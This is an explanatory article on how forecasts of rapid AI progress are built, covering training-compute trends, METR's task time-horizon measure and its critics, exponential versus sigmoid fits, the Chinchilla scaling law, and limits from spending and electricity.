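# Public trust in forecasts of rapid AI progress and the case for extrapolating trends

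## What a trend-based forecast of AI progress says

A trend-based forecast of AI progress takes a quantity that has grown quickly for some years and assumes it will keep growing at about the same rate. The quantity may be the amount of computation used to build an AI system, the money companies spend on computers, or the best system's score on a test. Since the early 2020s, researchers, company heads and campaigners have used such forecasts to argue that AI will soon change how people live and work, and that governments should prepare now. Sceptics reply that rapid growth often slows, and that even continued growth in these quantities may have little to do with daily life.

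Most of the argument concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text by predicting one word after another. A model's predictions are determined by internal numbers called parameters, which start at random values. To train the model, a company's computers run text through it and adjust the parameters to make its predictions slightly better. *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), an explainer in the Italian magazine Internazionale, likens the parameters to knobs. Turning one knob takes only a few additions and multiplications, but the largest models have trillions of knobs, and training goes through trillions of words. (Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The total number of operations is called training compute and is measured in floating-point operations,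 or FLOP. It is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text.

### Growth, doubling times and straight lines

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. Money in a savings account at 3% interest, for example, multiplies by 1.03 every year. A quantity that starts at x₀ and multiplies by g each year reaches x₀ × gᵗ after t years. People quote the speed either as the yearly factor g or as a percentage growth rate, and the two are easy to confuse. A quantity that multiplies by 5 each year has a growth rate of 400%, not 500%. The doubling time is 12 × ln 2 / ln g months, where ln is the natural logarithm.

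If g = 5, which is close to the figure for training compute, the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or about 5.2 months, and after three years the quantity is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times its starting value. Someone who saw only the first year, when the quantity went from 1 to 5, might assume that every later year would add the same 4 units and expect 13 after three years. Both forecasts fit the first year, but after six years the exponential one gives 15,625 and the linear one gives 25.

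On an ordinary graph, growth like this looks almost flat for years and then rises steeply at the right-hand edge, so a reader can see little except the last point or two. Analysts therefore usually plot it on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances mean equal factors and the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth then becomes a straight line. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* plots the largest training runs since 2010 this way, with each unit on the axis standing for a tenfold increase. A fivefold yearly rise climbs 0.7 of a unit a year, which is why specialists also speak of "0.7 orders of magnitude". The logarithmic axis also makes large misses look small, since a point that misses the line by a factor of three is less than half a unit away from it.

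Extrapolation means extending the fitted line past the last data point. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, gives an example in an analysis of models up to May 2024. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, which was the largest model of its time when it was released in May 2020. If training compute grew four to five times a year from there, the largest model of March 2023 would have taken between 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released that month, took 2 × 10²⁵.

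That is a good match, but it slightly overstates the method's accuracy because Epoch AI derived the four-to-fivefold rate from data that include GPT-4. Using only data from before GPT-3 would have given yearly growth factors from about 3 to 7, depending on which models one counts, and predictions from roughly 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 still falls inside that range, but the range is wide and grows with every further year. Growth at 5× a year gives a result a quarter higher than growth at 4× after one year, and three times as high after five.

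### What goes into AI, and who publishes it

Two organisations compile most of the public figures on inputs. Epoch AI publishes a dashboard, *Trends in AI*, which it updated on 5 November 2026, and a series of short *Data Insights*. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes a yearly AI Index, which covers inputs in the chapter *Research and Development* (2026). The latest growth rate for training data comes from the 2025 edition of the Index, as reported in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026).

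| Input | Unit | Latest trend | Source of the trend | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | parameters | reported counts near 1 trillion for three years | Stanford HAI | leading developers have stopped publishing it |
| Training data | tokens | doubling every 8 months, about 2.8× a year | Space War | leading developers have stopped publishing it |
| Training compute | FLOP | 5× a year since 2020, about 10,000-fold in all | Epoch AI | outsiders estimate it |
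| Cost of a training run | dollars | 3.5× a year | Epoch AI | outsiders estimate it |
| Capital spending of the largest cloud firms | dollars a year | fourfold from March 2023 to early 2026, about 1.6× a year | Epoch AI | the firms disclose it |

Capital spending is the most reliable of these series because listed companies have to report it. It is also growing the most slowly of the four that are rising. In 2025 Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI data centres and Google's parent Alphabet planned $85 billion of capital spending, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* describes total AI capital spending as approaching $1 trillion a year. Outsiders still have to estimate how much of a company's total goes to AI rather than to warehouses and offices.

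The flat line for parameters is probably misleading. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems, so the chart leaves those systems out. The flat line is also hard to reconcile with the growth in compute and data. If compute is roughly model size times data, and compute grows fivefold a year while data grow 2.8-fold, then model size should grow about 1.8-fold a year, unless developers are using the extra compute for later stages of training that improve a model's programming and mathematics. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the extra compute goes to larger models and how much to later training.

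Developers largely choose not to disclose this information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they reveal, found training data and training compute among the most opaque topics, yet IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest mark in the index's history. The index concluded that disclosure depends mostly on how much a company cares about it, rather than on industry-wide pressures.

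Epoch AI uses the developer's figure for training compute when there is one. Otherwise it estimates compute from the model's design and the amount of training text, or from the chips used and the length of the training run. It grades the results in *AI Models*, its database of more than 3,500 systems. A "confident" figure should be right to within a factor of 3, a "likely" one to within 10 and a "speculative" one to within 30. An error in a single figure has a smaller effect on the estimated growth rate over several years. For example, compute growing at 5× a year takes 5.7 years to rise 10,000-fold. If the last figure in that period were three times too low or too high, the true growth rate would be about 6× or 4× a year, respectively.

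For several models, developers revealed too little for Epoch AI to estimate compute by either method, so it inferred compute from the models' performance, using test scores for language models. This is a reasonable way to fill gaps in a table, but it is circular to then use those entries as evidence that more compute brings better scores.

Until recently, there was no public compute estimate for any of the closed models of 2026. There is now one for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. Internazionale gives almost 10²⁷ operations, compared with 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for the first GPT model of 2018. It notes that all these figures are estimates because the companies give no details. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, takes the same numbers from a New York Times article of October 2026. For Anthropic's models there is only guesswork. *Model size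 scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a model that is "probably Mythos 5".

PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes Huang, the head of Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, on a training run for Astra that used more than 100,000 chips. We can't calculate the compute used from the chip count without also knowing how long the run lasted and what share of the chips' top speed it achieved.

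If training compute had grown 4× to 5× a year from GPT-4, a September 2026 model would have taken between 2.7 and 5.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The estimate for Astra is a third to a sixth of that, which implies growth of only about 3× a year between OpenAI's two flagships. Measured from the first GPT model instead, the same estimate implies about 9× a year. Astra is only one company's flagship, while Epoch AI's series follows the five largest models at any time. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is close to what growth of 4× a year from GPT-4 would give for Grok 4's release date. The fivefold rate therefore holds as an average since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×, but the newest points are too few and too uncertain to show whether it still holds.

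The cost of a training run is estimated from its compute, so errors in the compute estimate carry over. Costs rise more slowly than compute because chips improve. Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. Dividing the 5× annual growth in compute by 1.49 gives about 3.4×, close to the 3.5× in Epoch AI's cost series. An earlier Epoch AI study of 45 leading models found that costs grew 2.4× a year, counting energy and the share of the hardware's price that each run used up.

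These figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for all research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Counting experiments, GPT-5 therefore probably used more compute than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller.

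Whole-company figures are easier to measure than those for single training runs, and they too are rising steeply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its computing capacity over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, but these figures include the chips that answer users' questions as well as those that train models.

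Few people produce these numbers, so when a newspaper, a dashboard and a policy paper agree, they may all be using the same estimate. Poleg's chart draws on Epoch AI's database. For their August 2026 New York Times report on the world's data centres, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues relied on Epoch AI and two similar groups because the industry reveals so little.

### Three claims that public debate merges

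"AI is growing exponentially" can mean that inputs are growing, that performance on tests is growing, or that society is about to change radically. People often switch from one meaning to the next within a paragraph, but each claim needs evidence beyond what supports the one before it.

The claim about inputs requires the fewest assumptions. Describing past growth takes only decent estimates, which exist for compute, cost and capital spending, but forecasting it also requires that whatever drove the growth will continue to drive it. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the trends appear set to continue through 2030, though other work from the same institute gives reasons for doubt. Longer training runs supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a sensible maximum of about nine months by around 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been adding compute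 faster than the world as a whole, which they can do only until they use most of what exists. After that, continued scaling would require chip production and spending to speed up.

Funding may also become a constraint, though opinion at Epoch AI leans against this happening soon. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 finding that the largest cloud firms' capital spending was on course to exceed their cash inflows by the end of the year. It also lists a case study in which Campbell Hutcheson argues, based on Anthropic's expansion, that funding is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

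To predict test performance from inputs, a forecaster needs a stable relation between the two. Researchers have fitted one, the scaling law, which relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. Internazionale illustrates the effect by giving three generations of GPT the same opening words, "Albert Einstein is known for". The first model continued with a senseless telephone conversation. GPT-2, with about 300 times the compute, wrote a fluent biography full of mistakes, including that Einstein was born in Berlin (he was born in Ulm). GPT-3.5, with 140,000 times the compute of the first, was mostly right. The improvement is obvious but, as the magazine concedes, hard to quantify.

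AI progress depends on better methods as well as greater inputs. Epoch AI credited scale with about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024, which leaves about a third for better methods. Stanford HAI describes an open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that comes close to Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of its training data. A forecast of capabilities based only on compute can therefore be too high if returns to scale shrink, or too low if methods improve faster than before.

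The choice of measure matters just as much, because it partly determines whether capability growth looks linear or exponential. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. The best score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) instead fits an exponential to the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It finds a doubling time of about seven months. The two measures cover overlapping years and many of the same models, so the shape of a curve cannot by itself show how fast AI is improving in the ways that matter to people.

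O'Neill and colleagues also conclude from their curve that AI systems become over three times more capable each year, and would be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. The arithmetic is sound if the trend holds. But they measure task length, and a system that can finish a three-hour task where its predecessor managed one hour is not necessarily three times as useful to an employer. They add that it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

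The claim about society depends on the answer to that question, among other things. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own office. They included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its capabilities index. None met the standard it sets for employees. The test covered only one small workplace, and models may meet the standard a year later, but it shows that a model can still get a record score without being usable as a colleague.

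Even if the models did pass, economic growth from AI would depend on firms adopting them profitably and customers wanting more of what those firms produce. O'Neill and colleagues collected estimates ranging from AI adding a few per cent to economic output over a decade to explosive growth. They attribute the gap largely to whether forecasters expect artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task that a human can. AI researchers expect it, while most economists leave it out and assume slow adoption and saturated demand. The low estimates also consider only recent models such as GPT-4, not their successors. An economist and an AI researcher could therefore agree on every input series in the table and still disagree about the economy in the 2030s.

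Two questions remain about forecasts of rapid AI progress. The first is whether they deserve trust, given how the trends were measured, how earlier forecasts turned out, and how much of the evidence is held by AI companies. The second is whether they are trusted by policymakers and the public, most of whom cannot check the figures and tend to judge exponential growth as if it were closer to linear.

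## How trend lines are fitted and what justifies extending them

Whether a trend-based forecast deserves trust depends partly on how the trend was fitted. The best-known trend line in AI forecasting comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which measures the length of task that a model can complete. This measure has no upper limit, unlike ordinary test scores, which stop at 100% and so cannot show whether growth is exponential over many years.

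### From test results to a line

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original set had 170. Of these, 66 take a person between one and 30 seconds, 97 take between about a minute and 30 hours, and seven are research problems that take at least eight hours. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips.

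METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half, so one very slow person distorts it less. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

The AI models then attempt the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its results, each model gets a set of tools and six attempts at every task, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success p on a task that takes humans a time t:

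p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. A model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and β = 1 should succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

The horizon doesn't measure how long an AI system can work unattended. In fact, the systems usually finish several times faster than people do.

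Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon h against its release date d and fits a straight line, ln h = a + b × d. If d is in days, the doubling time is ln 2 / b days. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the line accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithms. The fit is close, but a curve that later levels off can also look straight on a logarithmic axis in its early years.

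### The choice of years and tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks and calculated the doubling time over three periods. The longest horizon at the time was 320 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the three trends from there gives very different forecasts.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon one year later | Horizon two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
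| since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 250 hours |
| since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours | 1,600 hours |

After two years, the slowest trend gives a task length of nearly two working weeks, and the fastest gives about nine working months. Another published estimate of the long-run doubling time, about 210 days, would give a task length of 18 hours after one year.

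A trend line fitted to a shorter period can pick up a change of pace that a longer fit would average out, but it has few data points. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post about the January release, notes that only six models supported the first hint of a faster trend from 2024. The January estimates used 11 leading models in all, some of them from before 2024.

The fitted trend also depends on which tasks are selected. For models since 2023, METR's old task set gave a doubling time of 165 days and the new one gave 131. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new set is better, but says the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and that it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

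Multiplying human time by the same factor may also not always be an equal step in difficulty for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

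This could explain part of the acceleration since 2024, because models crossed the easy stretch in that year. On the new tasks, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling about every 80 days. Over the next nine months, up to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled about every 113 days, which is slower than the 89 days in the table but still much faster than 196. The acceleration therefore looks real, though the fastest line probably exaggerates it.

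### Objections to the tasks, the testers and the 50% bar

Critics also object to the measurements themselves. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites differences between the test tasks and real work that Kwa and colleagues listed in their own paper. Software can grade every task, no other agents take part, resources rarely run short, a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt, and little changes unless the AI system changes it. Kwa and colleagues also rated the tasks for "messiness", and no model they tested succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result.

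METR concedes much of this. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, and reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. It compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, since an experienced employee who knows the project would be quicker. Data from OpenAI also suggest that real work is harder. *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026.

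A forecaster can accept all this and still defend the trend, because the slope may be right even if the level is wrong. If horizons on real work were always a tenth of those on METR's tasks, real work would lag by 3.3 doublings, which is ten months at the fastest rate in the table and 21 months at the slowest. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends at very different levels for other kinds of task, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, although many of those data were less reliable. The defence fails if the gap keeps widening, as Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google.

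Witkin considers the human times an even bigger problem than the tasks. METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the original paper used 286 successful attempts at the 97 tasks in the middle range, or about three per task. METR also paid testers by the hour, so slower work earned more. Some of these concerns are addressed in METR's general description of its testers, which says they are skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average and that METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. It also paid bonuses for success and for being the fastest, which partly offset the incentive to work slowly. METR says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need.

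The effect on the forecast depends on the kind of error in the human times. If every time is too long by the same factor, the trend line is too high but the doubling time is still correct. If that factor grows with the length of the task, the line is also too steep. For example, if the true times rose only as the 0.9th power of the recorded ones, a doubling time of 196 days would really be 218. There may also be an error in the other direction, because METR counts only people who finished, and on the hardest tasks those are probably the fastest people. With only about three testers per task, nobody can tell which error is larger.

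Witkin also objects that some tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. He could match 35 of the 46 task families in the middle range to an earlier list, and 11 of those 35 had public solutions. Newer models have had more chances to see the answers, which could make the trend line steeper. METR's revision removed or repaired tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on, but a model that has memorised an answer can still pass a well-made task.

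The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised METR's measure in 2025. Marcus criticised it again in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, after METR put Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026. His main complaint is that a 50% success rate is a low bar. He argues that the chief weakness of these systems is unreliability, which a graph of 50% success does not address. He adds that the graph covers only software, and that even a 16-hour task is short compared with projects that an engineer may oversee for months or years.

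METR answers that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. In the example above, a model with a one-hour horizon at 50% would have a 99% horizon of 36 seconds. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which have grown at a similar rate, and it expects horizons at higher reliability levels to follow the same trend.

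If METR is right about that, we can express Marcus's objection as a delay. Naam reads an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Mythos Preview off METR's chart, about a quarter of the model's 50% horizon, so the 80% line trails the 50% line by two doublings, or six to 13 months. On the same curve, the 99% line would trail by 6.6 doublings, or 1.6 to 3.6 years. The 99% estimate assumes the curve holds at very high reliability, where METR has hardly any data, so Marcus's objection still stands for uses where errors have serious consequences.

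A 50% horizon describes a model's average success on tasks of about that length, and its success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours on the original task set. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learned which tasks belong to which group could use such a model much more safely than the 50% figure suggests.

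### Exponential or sigmoid?

Even with perfect measurements, more than one curve would fit them. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025. Their curve is

h = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂))

where d is again the release date, γ is the ceiling that the horizon approaches, and the other two numbers set the steepness and the timing. The curve's growth in minutes per month is fastest at its inflection point and slows down afterwards. Kwa and colleagues had tried a sigmoid and put the inflection far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

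They report an average squared error of 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. They warn that the comparison is unfair, because they chose their sigmoid to minimise squared errors in minutes and then scored both curves in minutes. METR had minimised squared errors in the logarithm of minutes, so that a miss by a factor of two counts equally for every model.

The difference is large when horizons run from two seconds to nearly three hours. If a curve gives 8 minutes for a model whose horizon is 4 minutes, it is wrong by a factor of two but adds only 16 to the total squared error in minutes. If it gives 150 minutes for a model whose horizon is 173 minutes, it is only 13% too low but adds 529. A score in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models.

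Ge and colleagues' own results show how much the fitting method matters. They also tried a more flexible exponential model, which could reproduce METR's curve almost exactly with one number set close to zero. It scored 2,875, more than eight times worse than METR's curve, because they had fitted it to the success or failure of individual attempts. A score that can change this much without a change in the family of curves is weak evidence about the shape of progress. The sigmoid also has three adjustable numbers to METR's two, and they scored every curve on the same data they had used to fit it.

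METR argues against fitting a sigmoid because it has seen no slowdown. A sigmoid is nearly exponential long before its inflection, and doubling its ceiling while moving the inflection later barely changes the early curve. When the horizon has reached a tenth of its ceiling, its percentage growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, which is far too little to see in data this noisy. Small changes in the data can therefore move the estimated ceiling enormously, and the lack of a visible slowdown is poor evidence that the ceiling is far away.

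The sigmoid implies a ceiling that later models can test. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection. On the old task set, OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks before the inflection, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, released five weeks after it, had a horizon of 109 minutes. The implied ceiling is therefore roughly 190 to 220 minutes, or less than four hours.

Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models, had already reached 289 minutes on that task set when the paper appeared, although its 95% confidence interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes included the ceiling. Later models exceed the ceiling much more clearly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Mythos Preview, with an interval of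 8.5 to 55 hours.

METR measured these two models on the new tasks, which tend to give recent models higher values. GPT-5's value rose by 55%, but raising the simple sigmoid's ceiling by the same percentage still leaves the ceiling below six hours. That is less than the lower end of the interval for Mythos Preview, so the simple sigmoid was wrong within months.

Ge and colleagues' other model, which is harder to dismiss, treats an AI system's ability as a product of two technologies, the base language model and the later training in reasoning. Each follows its own sigmoid, or S-curve. The base model's curve reached its inflection point in November 2024, just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the reasoning curve was due to reach its own in June 2026. While one technology levels off, a newer one can keep overall ability growing, so a series of S-curves can look like a single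 exponential.

They prove a general version of this for technologies with evenly spaced inflections. Before any of them levels off, k technologies multiplied together grow as e^(kx) over time x. The growth rate then falls towards zero as one after another levels off. Growth continues only if people keep inventing new technologies of similar importance. People who extend METR's trend line assume, explicitly or not, that this will happen.

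The two-technology model gives almost the same forecast as METR's exponential until about July 2026, so results from that spring cannot show which is more accurate. Both forecasts were too low for Mythos Preview. A seven-month doubling time, starting from the last of the 15 models, which had a time horizon of 173 minutes in November 2025, gives only about five hours by May 2026.

Some later evidence points against a plateau. METR revised its test again in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report by MIT Technology Review that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and the two-technology model does this better than the simple sigmoid. They never claimed to have shown that a plateau was coming.

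### Scaling laws as a mechanism

A curve that fits the past does not by itself give a reason to expect more of the same. The physical explanation for a trend can give one, and for language models the usual candidate is the scaling law. The best-known version comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They fitted this formula, now known by the name of their largest model, Chinchilla:

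L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens of training text, and L is the model's average error in predicting the next token. The 1.69 is the error that would remain for a perfect model, because nobody can predict exactly how a text will continue. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives L = 1.94. A model with that error is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 6.9 equally likely tokens. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the text, which takes a hundred times the compute, lowers L to 1.81, or 6.1 equally likely tokens. This halves the avoidable part of the error, which is the part above 1.69. Another hundredfold increase in compute, split the same way, would halve it again.

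The relation supports extrapolation because it is regular. The DeepMind researchers fitted it mostly to much smaller models and used it to choose Chinchilla's size. Chinchilla then outperformed a model with four times as many parameters. A company can estimate how well a large model will predict text before it pays to train it.

But the formula doesn't predict what the model will be able to do. Halving the avoidable error might mean better grammar, more facts or fewer mistakes in a long calculation. Forecasters have to use test results to fit a separate relation between prediction error and ability.

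Small improvements in accuracy could produce long horizons. Suppose a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while a model with a 0.5% chance of error has the same chance of completing 138. Halving the error rate thus doubles the length of task the model can complete, and halving it at regular intervals would make the horizon grow exponentially. Ge and colleagues cite Sinha and colleagues (2025), who make a similar argument about how gains in single-step accuracy compound.

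If mistakes fell in proportion to the avoidable prediction error, each doubling of the horizon would take a hundred times more compute. Compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so each doubling would take almost three years, while METR finds doubling times of three to seven months. The calculation is only a rough guide, because agents can often notice and repair their own mistakes, but it suggests that most of the growth in horizons comes from something other than better prediction of text. Ge and colleagues credit training in reasoning for the recent gains, while Marcus credits tools such as code interpreters and programs that check answers. The Chinchilla formula covers neither, so its regularity gives little assurance about how long those gains will last.

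### Inputs that can keep growing

Another reason to extend a trend is that companies can keep supplying whatever drives it. They have already ordered chips and started to build data centres, so growth over the next year or two depends largely on finishing those projects. Growth will be harder to sustain after that, because spending that grows exponentially soon reaches the size of the whole economy.

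Tom's Hardware reported in 2026, citing Financial Times figures, that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025. If their spending kept growing at that rate, it would reach about $4 trillion in 2029, more than a tenth of the current yearly output of the United States. Investors might fund that if AI were already earning trillions of dollars a year, but then the forecast of continued spending would rely on the economic success it is supposed to help predict.

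Electricity supply sets a similar limit. If OpenAI's computing capacity keeps tripling each year, it will grow from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to about 154 gigawatts at the end of 2029, around a third of the average electricity use of the whole United States. The company may use a larger share of the world's AI chips by then, but it would still need power stations and transmission lines, which take years to build.

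According to the Chinchilla formula, a shortage of text would limit the gains from making models larger. With the training text fixed at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would have an error of 1.85, compared with Chinchilla's 1.94. Developers would have to find more text, generate it with other models, or improve their systems in other ways, as they already do with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for solving problems.

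Spending on reinforcement learning may also be growing unusually fast only temporarily. It started as a small share of computing budgets, so companies could increase it much faster than their total spending. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* expects the fast trend since 2024 to slow in 2026 or 2027.

Marcus calls the general mistake the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby may double its weight in its first four months, and a seven-pound baby that kept doubling at that rate would weigh about a trillion pounds at age twelve. He lists energy and chips among the things that could stop AI from continuing to grow exponentially. The analogy is useful for showing that growth must end, but less useful for predicting when. We know when children stop growing because billions have done so, but nobody has watched AI development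 from start to finish. A limit ten doublings away would not affect the forecasts for the next few years.

If spending levelled off, the 49% yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar would still double the compute a company can buy about every 21 months. Training compute has doubled about every five months since 2020, so this would be a slowdown, though better methods would add to the gains. A forecaster who expects budgets to level off should therefore predict slower growth rather than a sudden plateau.

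AI systems might also make up for slower growth in spending by helping with the research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in November 2026 METR attributed most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to such help and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Progress could stay fast for some time after spending growth slows if METR is right, but it will slow along with spending growth if the economists are right.

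### Success on new data

The most direct reason to trust a trend line is that it has predicted data collected after it was drawn. METR's line has now been tested out of sample in this way several times. The results support the forecast that time horizons would keep growing quickly, but forecasts of the growth rate have been much less accurate.

When Kwa and colleagues published their paper in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had just come out, with a time horizon of about an hour. Extending the long-run trend from there, with a doubling every seven months, gives 3.3 hours for February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, reached about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its confidence interval was above 5 hours, so the long-run trend was clearly too slow. Kwa and colleagues had mentioned that growth might have sped up since 2024. A four-month doubling time, which METR considered possible,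 would have given eight hours, within the confidence interval.

Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Early in 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt saw reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, which had come out by then, had a horizon of 138 minutes on the tasks METR was then using. That month, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt put the horizon's doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). He concluded that progress had sped up by perhaps 50% but without any very large jumps.

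The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a more formal prediction on 14 January 2026. The best horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She set her median forecast higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have accelerated, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had closed more than a third of the gap between five and 24 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. Mythos Preview passed her 20th percentile of 15 hours in May.

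These tests cover one to two years, so they give good reason to expect growth over a similar period. They give much less reason to extend the line for five or ten years, because limits on inputs would have had little time to take effect during the tests. The objection that the tasks are too tidy also still stands, since every forecast concerned the same kind of task.

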